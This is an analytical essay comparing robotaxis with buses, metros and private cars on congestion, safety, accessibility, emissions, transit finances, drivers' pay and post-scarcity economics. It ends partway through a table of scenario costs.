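Under the Texas planning figure, fully automated and connected traffic would raise freeway capacity by 33%. That would not make room for the measured 60% increase in driving, even if no bus passengers switched to cars. Half that increase, 30%, would use nearly all the added capacity.

The two experiments also allow a rough comparison between owning and hailing. About 18% of the Sacramento households' driving in private cars during the chauffeur weeks was empty, compared with 46% of Waymo's driving through 2025. But the households drove 160 miles for every 100 they had driven before. Robotaxis with Waymo's share of empty miles would drive 187 miles to provide the original 100 miles of travel. They would add less traffic than private self-driving cars if the fare made passengers cut their car travel by more than 14%. That seems likely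 even at the fare forecast for 2035, which is three and a half times the running cost of a private car.

### New road space fills up

Induced travel is the extra travel people do because travelling has become cheaper, faster or easier. New roads caused it long before self-driving cars existed. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner compared American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Where an area had 10% more miles of interstate highway lanes, people drove about 10% more on those highways.

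Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so that pattern alone does not prove that roads create traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore used a 1947 highway plan, railway routes from 1898 and the paths of early explorers to predict where highways would be. Those old routes influenced how many highways a city got but had little to do with its recent traffic. This method gave almost the same result. The added driving came from residents driving more, businesses moving more goods by road and, to a smaller extent, people moving to the area.

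If self-driving cars let each lane carry more vehicles, the same process would probably fill the added capacity. People drive more when trips get faster, whether because of a new lane or because cars follow one another more closely. A one-third gain in freeway capacity would then lead to about a third more driving, and traffic would eventually be about as slow as before. The extra trips would still benefit the people who made them. Extra capacity on an uncongested road saves no time, so it should attract little traffic.

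Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that providing more public transport reduced driving. When some drivers switch to a new train, others take their place on the road. A new railway is therefore unlikely to end traffic jams, but it still lets more people reach the city. The finding also suggests that closing a railway would add fewer cars in the long run than its passenger numbers imply, because some people would give up the trip, move or change jobs.

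### Working in the car and living farther out

Self-driving cars could also increase travel without making it faster. Suppose a commuter drives at 30 miles an hour and values time at $20 an hour. Each mile takes two minutes, worth 67 cents, and adds 37 cents in running costs, for a generalised cost of $1.04. If the commuter can work, read or sleep in the car, an hour of travel might count as a cost of only $10, which would reduce the generalised cost to 70 cents a mile.

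Cheaper travel makes living far from work more attractive. Suppose rent falls by $70 a month for the first mile out from the centre, $68 for the second, $66 for the third, and so on. For a commuter who makes 40 one-way trips a month, each extra mile costs about $41 a month as a driver and $28 as a passenger in a private self-driving car, including the value of their time. The best distance to live from the centre rises from about 14 miles to about 21. The commute grows from 29 minutes to 42, and a city that spread this way in every direction would cover more than twice the area.

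Hailing has the opposite effect. At $1.30 a mile, each extra mile from work costs the commuter $65 a month, even when time in the car is counted at half its usual value. At that rate, the best place to live is only two or three miles from the centre. In practice, someone who wanted a house in the suburbs would buy a car instead of paying that fare every day. The example also assumes that speeds stay constant, although traffic from the longer commutes would slow everyone down.

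The chauffeur experiments offer some evidence for this change in how people value time. In Sacramento, 90% of participants expected to enjoy travel more in a self-driving car, and 75% expected to get more done. They made only 5% more social and recreational trips, but those trips were 46% longer on average. A week is too short to see whether anyone would move house, but in the earlier experiment only two of the 13 participants thought self-driving cars would lead them to move, which is weak evidence against a large effect.

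Self-driving cars would let people read or work on the way, as train passengers already can, removing one of the train's advantages over driving. They could also encourage homebuilding in places too spread out for a bus or train to serve well. But less demand for parking could make city centres denser. Downtown San Francisco has about 40,000 parking spaces, and replacing some of them with homes and offices would put more people within walking distance of a station. Private self-driving cars could free that land too by parking elsewhere, but their owners would have more reason to live at the edge of the city, and the cars would still have to carry them downtown each morning.

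## Who gains and who pays

Fares and travel times don't account for crashes, pollution, or the effects on people who cannot drive or cannot pay much. For several of these effects, the value of a robotaxi trip depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled.

### Crashes per passenger-mile

In September 2026 Waymo published crash results for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers there, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The company analysed its own cars, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal safety authorities receive the crash data. The cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Deaths are too rare to compare yet, since at the national rate human drivers would be in crashes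 that kill about three people over that distance.

Those results imply about 0.68 injury crashes per million vehicle-miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. A Waymo carries about 0.75 passengers on average because it drives some miles empty, so its rate is 0.91 per million passenger-miles. If the same groups drove themselves, with 1.4 people in each car, the rate would be 2.7. Measured per passenger-mile instead of per vehicle-mile, Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 66% for all injury crashes, and from 95% to about 91% for serious ones.

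The transport writer David Zipper says in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Why robot driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers* (2026) that the empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. They offset only part of the safety advantage, because Waymo's cars would have to drive about 82% of their miles empty to lose all of it.

Self-driving cars compare less well with trains on safety. The Next Mile's *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?*, by an author who works in public transport, compares Waymo with BART, the San Francisco area's metro. Waymo had 0.33 crashes causing at least a moderate injury per million passenger-miles, ten times BART's rate of 0.033 injuries and deaths. The comparison leaves out suicides, and most of BART's injuries came from assaults and similar incidents.

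BART is much safer than most American public transport, though. Novak (2026), in *Safety Data Trends*, gives official counts of everyone hurt, including non-passengers. Dividing the 2023 counts by the distances in APTA's *2025 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2025) gives 0.42 injuries per million passenger-miles on metros and trams and 1.03 on buses and dial-a-ride vehicles. The Next Mile estimates that about 30% of Waymo's injury crashes are moderate or worse, which gives a rate of 0.27 across all five areas. A robotaxi may therefore already be safer than the average American bus. But the definitions differ, and the public transport figures include assaults and falls in stations.

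Deaths give a different picture again, depending on who counts.

| Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | People aboard | Everyone | Without rail suicides and trespassers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Buses | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Metros and trams | 0.19 | 1.66 | 0.48 |

The first column comes from USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, and the 0.78 is the National Academies' 2015 figure for all highway travel. The rest use Novak's counts and APTA's distances for 2023. A passenger is about six times safer on a bus than in a car. When harm to pedestrians and other road users is included, the average bus is only slightly safer than a car, because it carries so few people. An extra passenger on a bus that is already running adds almost no danger to anyone outside it.

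### What the robotaxi trip replaces

If Waymo's passengers would otherwise have driven, every million miles they travel by Waymo prevents about 1.8 injury crashes. If they would have hailed a car with a human driver, who drives 40% of the distance empty, the switch prevents about 3.6, assuming that ride-hail drivers crash as often per mile as other people. If they would have taken a train that still runs without them, the switch adds about 0.9 crashes and prevents less than 0.1 injuries aboard the train. Trips that nobody would otherwise have made also add about 0.9 crashes per million miles.

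Waymo therefore reduces injury crashes overall if at least a third of its passenger-miles replace private driving, even if the rest prevent no crashes. Current use probably meets that threshold, since most Americans travel by car. A robotaxi service that drew most of its passengers from a metro would not.

Robotaxis could also lead cities to spread out, which over time would remove some of their safety benefit. Todd Litman, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *These Charts Explain Why Public Transit Is Safer Than Driving*, finds that neighbourhoods built around public transport have about a fifth as many traffic deaths per resident as car-oriented ones. Public transport accounts for only part of the difference, because people in those neighbourhoods also walk more and drive more slowly over shorter distances.

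### Disability and dial-a-ride

Robotaxis offer the most to people who cannot drive but can get in and out of a car alone. Waymo quotes an official of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who says blind riders can count on being able to bring their guide dogs. The Epilepsy Foundation Texas, a Waymo partner, also welcomes the service. In Nashville, teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride alone on an account linked to a parent's.

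Buses usually serve wheelchair users better than self-driving cars do. According to METRO Magazine, 99.8% of American buses were accessible in 2024. American law requires agencies with fixed routes to provide dial-a-ride trips for people whose disabilities keep them off ordinary buses, and forbids those agencies to refuse a trip for lack of vehicles. This duty applies only to agencies with fixed routes, so a city that closed its buses could also end the legal right to a dial-a-ride trip.

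APTA's *2024 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2025) gives operating costs for 2022 that work out at $49 per dial-a-ride trip and $9 per bus trip. Dial-a-ride passengers paid an average of $3.46. In Broward County, Florida, a dial-a-ride trip cost $39 to $46 in the two years for which the county gives figures. The vehicles average 0.87 passengers over all their miles, barely more than a Waymo, so the agency pays a driver to provide something close to a private taxi.

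The average dial-a-ride trip is 7.8 miles. A robotaxi trip of that length would cost about $46 at Waymo's San Francisco price for medium-length rides, saving almost nothing, or about $25 at Tesla's average fare. An agency could offer robotaxis to passengers who need no help and keep its own drivers for those who do. But a car that comes within minutes would attract people who now avoid dial-a-ride because they have to book ahead. If the number of trips doubled, the agency would save nothing even at $25 a trip.

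### Low incomes, smartphones and distance

By February 2026, only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). The USC Schaeffer Center found that 5% of Los Angeles residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, while 28% had used Uber, Lyft or a similar service. The robotaxi users were younger and better educated than other residents.

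Price keeps many others from using robotaxis. Walker cites an estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might eventually cost 66 cents a mile, about a fifth of Tesla's recent average in San Francisco but still nearly twice the 34 cents a mile that riders pay for New York's public transport. He adds that whether poorer people can travel affects everyone. Employers need workers who can reach low-wage jobs, and someone without a bus often gets a lift from a relative, who then drives home alone.

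Passengers hail a Waymo through an app, so a person without a smartphone needs someone else to order the ride. Anyone who can reach the stop and pay can board a bus, and many agencies take dial-a-ride bookings by phone.

People who live far from a public transport stop could gain the most from self-driving cars, if the cars serve their area. LAist reported in 2026 that Waymo did not serve the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley or Southeast Los Angeles. California has since approved a much larger area, and Hubbard notes that Waymo's reports to the state now list 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. But the published version hides the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo picks people up in poor neighbourhoods or only has permission to.

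### Energy and emissions at real loads

American buses carried an average of 5.8 passengers over all their miles in 2023, according to APTA's totals, and metro and tram cars carried about 17. The table combines those loads with round figures for energy use, which are 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile for an electric car, 2.2 for an electric bus and 6 for a metro car, and 25 miles to the gallon for a petrol car and 4.5 for a diesel bus. The robotaxi uses another 0.07 kilowatt-hours a mile for its computers and sensors and carries an average of 0.73 passengers, the latest California figure. For electricity, the table uses emissions of 370 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average.

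| | Passengers | Energy per passenger-mile | CO₂ per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric robotaxi | 0.73 | 0.51 kWh | 190 g |
| Private electric car | 1.4 | 0.21 kWh | 80 g |
| Private petrol car | 1.4 | 0.96 kWh | 250 g |
| Electric bus | 5.8 | 0.38 kWh | 140 g |
| Diesel bus | 5.8 | 1.5 kWh | 390 g |
| Metro | 17 | 0.35 kWh | 130 g |

An electric robotaxi pollutes less than a petrol car but uses more than twice as much energy per passenger-mile as a private electric car. It emits half as much carbon dioxide per passenger-mile as a diesel bus with an average load. A diesel bus emits less than the robotaxi once it carries more than about 12 people, and an electric bus needs only five passengers to do so. In a dense European or Asian city, where buses run much fuller, even an old diesel bus may emit less than the robotaxi.

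Average emissions per person are misleading when a bus or train would run anyway. A passenger who leaves it for a robotaxi adds close to the full 190 grams, however much the bus or train emits per person. The figures also exclude emissions from making the vehicles and from any extra travel that results from robotaxis. As electricity gets cleaner, the differences in emissions among the electric vehicles will shrink, but their advantage over the petrol car and the diesel bus will grow.

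### Lost riders and service cuts

Supporters of public transport fear a spiral in which robotaxis take some riders, the transit agency loses their fares and cuts service, and worse service drives away more riders. How far the spiral goes depends on who pays for the buses.

Suppose a transit agency loses 10% of its riders, and every 10% cut in service then drives away another 6%. Fares covered only 11% of the operating cost of American buses in 2022, so losing a tenth of them removes about 1% of the budget. If the agency cuts service to match, ridership ends up only 10.7% lower. If fares cover 70% of costs, as they do on some busy metros, the final loss is 17%. If politicians cut the whole budget in proportion to ridership, the loss is 25%. Losing public support is therefore a bigger threat to American agencies than losing fares. A fee on robotaxis could easily replace the lost fare revenue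 but would do little to restore public support.

Studies of Uber and Lyft disagree about whether ride-hailing raises or lowers public transport ridership. *Is Uber a Substitute or Complement for Public Transit?* (Hall, Palsson and Price, 2018) found that ridership at the average American agency was about 5% higher two years after Uber arrived. *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt, 2019) found that ride-hailing cut bus ridership by 1.7% and metro ridership by 1.3% for each year after it arrived. The first study includes many small agencies and covers years when Uber was smaller, while the second covers big cities and later years. Ride-hailing may have helped people reach stations at first, then drawn them away from public transport as it grew.

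A University of California, Davis survey of passengers found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips in three parts of California replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, according to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024). Almost 6% of all the trips surveyed were ones that people would not otherwise have made. 48 Hills (2024) reports that Uber told investors, when it listed its shares, that it could replace private cars and public transport "one use case at a time".

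The evidence on robotaxis is much thinner. YipitData used electronic receipts to follow 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who first used Waymo in the second half of 2025. A year later, their total ride-hailing trips had risen by 11%, and their use of Uber had fallen no faster than that of people who never tried Waymo. Most of their Waymo rides therefore seem not to have replaced Uber rides. The receipts don't show whether they would otherwise have taken a bus, walked, driven their own car or stayed at home. These customers were also unusually heavy users of Uber, so later Waymo customers may behave differently.

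There are still too few robotaxis to test the spiral. Waymo's half a million rides a week carry about 36 million passengers a year, while Americans made 7 billion trips on public transport in 2023. Even if all those passengers had switched from buses or trains, national ridership would be only 0.5% lower. The recovery from the pandemic would hide a change that small. According to METRO Magazine, bus ridership is back to 86% of its 2019 level and rail to 72%. An effect would be easier to detect in San Francisco, where Waymo's rides are concentrated. As for public support, Bay Area voters chose in November to pay more for public transport.

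### Waymo's discount for public transport users

In September 2026 Waymo began giving Bay Area customers a $2.85 credit, the price of a San Francisco bus ride, when they use public transport and a Waymo within two hours of each other. They must pay for both with a Visa card linked to the app. Waymo is also leasing 40 parking spaces at stations on Caltrain, a commuter railway, so that cars can wait there for passengers. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) collects reactions to the program.

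Cyrus Hall, a San Francisco campaigner, suspects that the scheme will give politicians an excuse not to improve public transport. American agencies have most reason to fear this part of the spiral, though nobody has shown that it is happening. Hall also objects to the price. At $15 to $20 a ride, taking a Waymo to and from the station every working day would cost roughly $5,300 to $7,500 a year after the credits, excluding train fares. Owning a new car costs about $7,300 a year before any driving.

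Adina Levin of Seamless Bay Area, another campaign group, agrees that ride-hailing can help outside city centres, where buses are infrequent. She recently took an Uber for the last two miles of a trip because the bus would have made her late. The credit suits journeys like that, but it also goes to someone who takes the train to dinner and then, within two hours, takes a Waymo all the way home instead of the train. Waymo could avoid this by limiting the credit to rides that begin or end at a station.

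### Drivers' pay

More than 800,000 Californians drive for Uber, Lyft and similar services, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). San Diego's transit board asked the state for some local control over Waymo, and a city council member complained that the cars "literally replace people". O'Malley, who supports self-driving cars, accepts that most of Britain's 100,000 Uber drivers will probably lose that work.

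The measured effects on rideshare drivers are so far small and mixed. The measurements come mainly from Gridwise, which collects data from drivers. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% in cities with robotaxis and by 2.6% nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. The fall in Los Angeles was nearly 10%. The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay* reports that hourly pay in 2025 was down by between 3.8% and 6.9% in four robotaxi cities.

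In San Francisco, however, drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The typical passenger still paid $16.95, but the platform's cut fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may be taking less to keep drivers and customers while they compete with Waymo. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Gridwise cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities.

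Truslow and Higgins expect full-time drivers to suffer most, because robotaxis will take the steady all-day trips and leave people to cover the peaks. Some drivers will find work servicing the cars. A new depot in Nashville that cleans and charges Waymos employs about 70 people, roughly half of them former Lyft drivers, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Former Lyft Drivers Get Jobs Cleaning the Robotaxis That Replaced Them*. Some of the workers interviewed prefer the steady hours, but 70 jobs are too few to employ all of a city's drivers.

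The work drivers lose is also dangerous. According to figures in *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation* (Savage, 2013), taxi and limousine workers in 2009 were about five times as likely to die on the job as construction workers. Assaults and other violence caused 55% of the taxi and limousine workers' deaths. Drivers who find other work benefit from leaving this danger behind, but those who don't are left without a wage.

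### Giving poorer travellers more weight

Whether a city should replace a bus with robotaxis can depend on how much it counts a dollar lost by a poor passenger against a dollar saved by a taxpayer. Take the bus trip from the start of the comparison, which costs $2.50 and takes 45 minutes, and the robotaxi that takes 24. Suppose 60 people an hour ride the bus, all of them value their time at $10 an hour, and closing the route would save taxpayers $300 an hour. (Richer travellers may have left for robotaxis already, so closing the bus costs them nothing.)

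| Robotaxi fare | Passengers' loss per hour | Taxpayers' saving | Weight above which keeping the bus is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $0 | $300 | None |
| $10 | $240 | $300 | 1.25 |
| $18 | $720 | $300 | 0.42 |

At $18, the city should keep the bus even if it counts everyone's dollars equally. At $6, closing it hurts none of these passengers. Giving a poor passenger's dollar more weight changes the decision only between those two figures. At $10, for example, the city would close the route if it counted all dollars equally, but keep it if it counted a poor passenger's dollar as worth two of a taxpayer's.

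Some analysts value everyone's time at the same rate, so that a poor person's hour does not count for less. Here that would favour the robotaxi. At $20 an hour, passengers' estimated loss from a $10 fare drops from $4 a trip to 50 cents, which makes closing the bus look nearly harmless even though they would still be giving up money they need more than the 21 minutes saved. Giving their dollars more weight describes their position better than raising the value of their time.

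The city could also close the route and give each passenger $4 a trip. That costs $240 and leaves taxpayers $60 better off. It works however heavily passengers' losses are weighted against taxpayers' gains, provided that the payments last and every passenger can use the cars. If five of the 60 could not, because they use wheelchairs or have no smartphone, they would need another way to travel. If the city provided neither that nor the payments, taxpayers would save $300 and the other 55 passengers would lose $220 between them. The five would then have to lose only $16 each for passengers' losses to equal the taxpayers' saving.

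## What would stay scarce if labour, vehicles and energy were nearly free

The comparisons so far have used today's costs or forecasts for about 2035. Suppose instead that advanced automation made drivers, vehicles and electricity cost almost nothing. A robotaxi ride and a seat on a bus would both be nearly free, so the choice between them would depend on what was still scarce.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that scarcity would move to other things rather than disappear. Some critics go further and reject the idea of post-scarcity, saying that space, energy, health, security and status will always be in short supply, and that the world already produces enough to end extreme poverty but has not done so. Their opponents answer that health does not belong on the list, because a healthy person needs only steady upkeep, whereas competition for status never ends. They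 add that free food, housing and time would greatly improve most people's lives even if a small elite kept the best of everything. Both sides could be right about transport, because rides might be free for everyone even though not everyone could travel quickly to the same place at the same hour.

### Driving, vehicles and energy

Automation has already begun to replace drivers. In the earlier estimate for a Waymo, supervisors, cleaners and field staff still cost 40 cents of the $1.14 per vehicle-mile, and more capable machines could do most of their work too. Imas gives the best argument that some human jobs would remain. He expects richer customers to spend more on services where a human being is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing and live performance. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. In an experiment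 by Imas and Graelin Mandel, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print but only 21% to the value of one made by AI.

Few passengers take a taxi for the driver's company, so this argument applies better to an attendant who helps people aboard or makes a late-night train feel safer. Philip Trammell, who examines the same question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, doubts that richer societies will keep spending more on human work. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy.

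Vehicles are probably the easiest input to make cheap. Baidu already builds a robotaxi for less than a third of the estimated cost of a Waymo, and robots could take over most of the remaining work in mines and factories. Shortages of particular materials could slow this down. For example, China refines about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026, *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*). But road space would stay scarce, because a free car takes up as much of it as an expensive one, and a company that paid nothing for its cars could afford to keep thousands of them just for rush hour.

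Energy is harder to judge. The economist Anton Korinek (2021) lists land and energy among the main inputs that people cannot reproduce in the long run, and expects their owners to collect the gains from automation. Candelon and colleagues report that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and are on track to use about 950 in 2030. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which would take about 960 terawatt-hours in electric cars. Electric cars and data centres could therefore compete for power.

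However, the bottlenecks that Candelon and colleagues describe are mostly in equipment, such as turbines, transformers and grid connections, and automated factories could make more of it. Rides can also be cheap without free energy, because energy is a small part of their cost. If its price rose fivefold, the cost of running a Waymo would rise from $1.14 to $1.46 per vehicle-mile.

### Construction

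Tunnels and buildings would be much cheaper if machines could build them without workers, but builders would still need permission to start. According to Frankel's *Abundance* (2025), California has spent about $14.4 billion over 17 years on a high-speed railway and completed only 60 miles of track. China built more than 23,000 miles of high-speed railway in the same period. Lower wages alone cannot explain a gap that large. Frankel, an economist, blames American permit rules and lawsuits, though he thinks some restrictions are necessary, such as those that protect national parks.

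AI could help officials process applications faster, but it could also help opponents write more objections. Changing the law might do more. In October 2025 California's governor signed a bill that makes it easier to get permission for dense housing within half a mile of a major railway station.

Cheap construction would remove the main financial objection to a new metro, the cost of the tunnel. It would also make road tunnels affordable, so it would not settle the choice between trains and cars.

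### Land in wanted places

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, explain why land could become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. They model an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for human workers:

**Output = F(K, H + M)**

Adding machines that do human work makes labour more plentiful, so wages fall and the owners of the other inputs to production earn more. If those inputs are factories, investors can build more until wages recover, but if they are land, investors can't add more, and the landowners keep the gains.

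Suppose, for illustration, that output equals the square root of land times labour. With 100 units of land and 100 workers, output is 100, and in a competitive market workers and landowners get 50 each. Adding 300 machine workers doubles output to 200. Landowners now receive 100 and the owners of the machines 75, while the human workers receive only 25. (In a real rich economy, land earns a much smaller share than this.)

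A tax of 25 on the landowners would cover what the workers lost and leave the landowners with 75. It would not reduce output, because the amount of land stays the same however much its owners earn. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that automation could leave everyone better off if governments can tax such gains.

Landowners have gained this way before. Two of Britain's five richest families in 2014 were those of a duke and an earl whose ancestors owned fields that later became part of London, according to the World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014).

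The same can happen with housing. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city in which rich property owners take the homes near the centre, and workers have to move to the edge and commute for longer. Free rides would not shorten that commute, but they would make living at the edge cheaper, which the example leaves out.

Suppose a central home saves a commuter 30 minutes and $10 in fares each way, on 40 one-way trips a month. If the commuter values time at $20 an hour, the home saves $400 a month in time and $400 in fares, so the commuter would pay up to $800 a month more to live in the centre. If rides became free, that would fall to $400. The premium for central land would return to $800 only if people came to value their time at $40 an hour.

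### The value of people's time

Time would still be scarce, but automation can make travelling less tedious and nearly eliminate some waiting. Under the square-root rule, the best bus frequency keeps rising as the cost of a run approaches zero, until the stops have no room for more buses.

It is unclear how much people without jobs would value their time. Someone with no shift to get to may not mind waiting ten minutes, which would favour buses and pooled rides. But people with plenty of money and many ways to enjoy themselves may pay a lot to avoid a delay. Candelon and colleagues give the example of a streaming service that can offer a thousand films to a viewer who has only one evening. That viewer might resent spending half the evening in traffic.

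### Crowding and the car as a luxury

The British economist Fred Hirsch argued in the opening part of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some kinds of scarcity are much easier to eliminate than others. A richer society can give everybody more food and clothing, but not the best house in town. Hirsch introduced the term "positional good", which now usually means a good whose value depends on others not having it.

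Hirsch never precisely defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs it as a scarce good whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least for some years. People may want such a good because few others have it, as with a status symbol. But Hirsch also included goods "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use", such as roads. Drivers stuck in traffic are competing for the same road at the same time, whether or not they envy anyone or care about status.

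If cars were free, owning one would no longer impress the neighbours, and people might compete for status through something else. But the roads would get more crowded.

According to Tyssedal, Hirsch thought a scarce good could be allocated in three ways. If access is open, people crowd it until it is less worth having. If it has an owner, it goes to whoever can pay most. If people have to qualify for it, as with a top job, they put more and more effort into qualifications. Free roads get crowded, while a congestion charge works more like an auction.

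Unlike private land in the centre, most streets already belong to the public, so a city that charges for road space collects the rent itself and can share it out. If the city doesn't charge, drivers lose time in congestion instead, and nobody else gains the time they lose.

Fred Hirsch's son Donald suggested another way to share road space, in an essay included in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. London could give every resident, even those with no wage, vouchers for the same amount of road space each year and let people trade them. Poorer residents would probably sell more of their vouchers and so travel less by car, but they would at least receive money for it.

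The French philosopher André Gorz made a similar argument about cars in *The social ideology of the motorcar* (1973), three years before Hirsch's book. He compared the car to a seaside villa, which not every family can have, since giving 14 million families ten metres of coast each would take 140,000 kilometres. A vacuum cleaner or a bicycle stays useful when everyone has one, but a car loses its speed advantage when other cars fill the road. He argued that people then came to need cars anyway, because cities spread out to make room for them and railways closed.

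Gorz's argument is most convincing for crowded city centres. Making cars free would not weaken it, because even more of them would be on the road. But a car in a small town is just as useful when the neighbours have one too, and many Americans live where the roads have spare capacity.

He also cites an estimate by the social critic Ivan Illich that the typical American spent 1,500 hours a year on a car to travel 6,000 miles, an average of 4 miles an hour. That total includes the hours people worked to pay for the car, its fuel and its insurance. At 25 miles an hour, the driving would take 240 hours, so most of Illich's total could disappear if cars were free, but the time spent in traffic would remain.

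Gorz wanted self-driving taxis, bicycles, streetcars and buses to replace private cars in towns where people could walk to most of what they needed. He thought this was no longer possible in cities built around the car, such as Los Angeles and Houston. Robotaxis now operate in both cities, though most residents still own cars.

### Making more usable space

Cities can address the scarcity of space that Hirsch and Gorz describe by building upward, since most people want floor space rather than bare land. But location still matters. Houses in parts of rural Japan stand empty while people compete for flats in Tokyo to be near jobs, friends and shops.

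Building upward adds housing but puts more people on the same streets. If a district doubled its homes and workplaces, and each person made as many trips as before, the share of trips by car would have to halve to keep traffic the same. Cheap towers therefore strengthen Walker's argument about space, unless residents can walk to most places or the city adds roads.

Tunnels can add road space. At today's traffic flow and passenger loads, matching Washington's Orange Line would take 11 tunnel lanes of robotaxis in each direction. That would be extremely expensive today, but might not be if machines could dig tunnels for almost nothing. Gorz objected that cars can't leave a fast road any faster than the streets at the end can absorb them. Tunnels could avoid this by letting passengers out beneath buildings, though the stopping places would need a lot of room. Tunnelling is the best reply to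 Walker, but only if digging becomes cheap and the city permits it.

Faster travel can also increase the supply of well-placed land. Doubling the average speed from 15 to 30 miles an hour extends a half-hour trip from 7.5 miles to 15, which makes the area within half an hour of the centre four times as large. Homes in that area should become cheaper, because many more of them offer the same journey time.

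But the centre doesn't grow. If the larger area filled up at the same density and its residents visited as often, the centre would have four times as many visitors. Their cars would slow one another down and undo part of the gain, as happened on the new highways that Duranton and Turner studied. Some of the extra land would also lose its appeal. Hirsch's example, as Tyssedal recounts it, was a suburb that people choose for its access to the countryside until another suburb goes up beyond it. Faster travel would help more if it let several smaller centres grow instead of bringing everyone to one.

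### Travelling less or at other times

Demand for travel could also fall if people met through screens or more lifelike forms of remote presence. This has probably happened to some extent already, since American rail ridership is still well below its pre-pandemic level and many office workers now work from home part of the week. But people also use free time to travel. In the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, driving rose far more among older participants than in busy families with children, and people without jobs might behave more like the older participants.

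People would at least not all have to travel at 8 a.m. Millard-Ball studied car trips to downtown San Francisco. If people spread those trips evenly over 16 waking hours, about a third fewer would begin each hour than in the morning peak, and downtown would be about as busy all day as it was in the middle of the day. That would be a large improvement, but if the number of trips then grew by 52%, traffic would be as heavy as in the morning peak for all 16 hours.

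Some activities also happen at a fixed time. Candelon and colleagues report that a record 159 million people went to concerts and other shows run by Live Nation in 2025. People can't put off a concert until the roads are clear, as they can a shopping trip. If Imas is right, more work will involve meeting people in person. He counts nearly 50 million Americans already working in fields such as education, care and hospitality. Their pupils, patients and guests have to be there with them, and many will want to come at similar hours. If Trammell is right instead, fewer people will have work to go to, but they may still go out in the evening.

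People can also choose to live somewhere less crowded. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, complains that Hirsch saw positional goods everywhere, and argues that someone who can't afford Manhattan can live perfectly happily in Minneapolis or Omaha. Moving would be easier if automation freed people from having to live near a job. But it would help less for someone whose family and friends are in Manhattan, and if enough people moved to the same pleasant smaller city, its roads would fill up too.

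A fall in commuting could weaken the case for trains more than the case for cars. Mass transit saves the most space when many people want to go to the same place at once, and commuting to a city centre is the main reason they do. If people travelled at all hours to scattered places, fewer new metro lines would be worth building, even if tunnelling cost almost nothing.

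## The comparison recalculated under four assumptions about scarcity

The scenarios use three places where 100, 2,000 and 20,000 people an hour, respectively, travel in the busier direction at rush hour. The first might be a road through an outer suburb, the second a main road into a mid-sized city, and the third a route into the centre of a very large one. Everyone travels five miles. The calculations are original and use the costs and traffic flows from earlier sections. They show what each assumption implies and are not forecasts for any real city.

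If everyone travels by robotaxi, with an average of 0.75 passengers per car and 1,900 cars an hour in each lane, one lane carries 1,425 people an hour. The three places then need about 0.07, 1.4 and 14 lanes. The busiest place would still need 3.5 lanes if each lane carried four times as many people. All these lane counts double on a street where the lights are green half the time.

### One trip, four assumptions

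The cost of a trip here is the cost of providing it plus the value of the traveller's extra time, at $20 an hour. Extra time is any time beyond what a car would take on an empty road. A robotaxi passenger waits five minutes. A bus or metro passenger loses ten minutes to walking and stops, and also waits for half the time between services. A bus holds 60 people and returns empty.

The metro calculation uses a construction cost of $406 million a mile, the average for 755 urban rail lines in the Transit Costs Project's *What the data is telling us*. It also uses annual interest and wear equal to 5% of that cost, 200,000 riders a day on the line, a train every three minutes, and a guessed running cost of 40 cents per passenger-mile. Once vehicles and energy are free, buses and trains come every two minutes.

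| What is nearly free | People per hour | Separate cars | Shared vehicles | Better choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (today) | 100 | $9.30 | Bus, $13.00 | Cars | Waiting time |
| | 2,000 | $9.30 | Bus, $7.60 | Bus | Passengers per bus |
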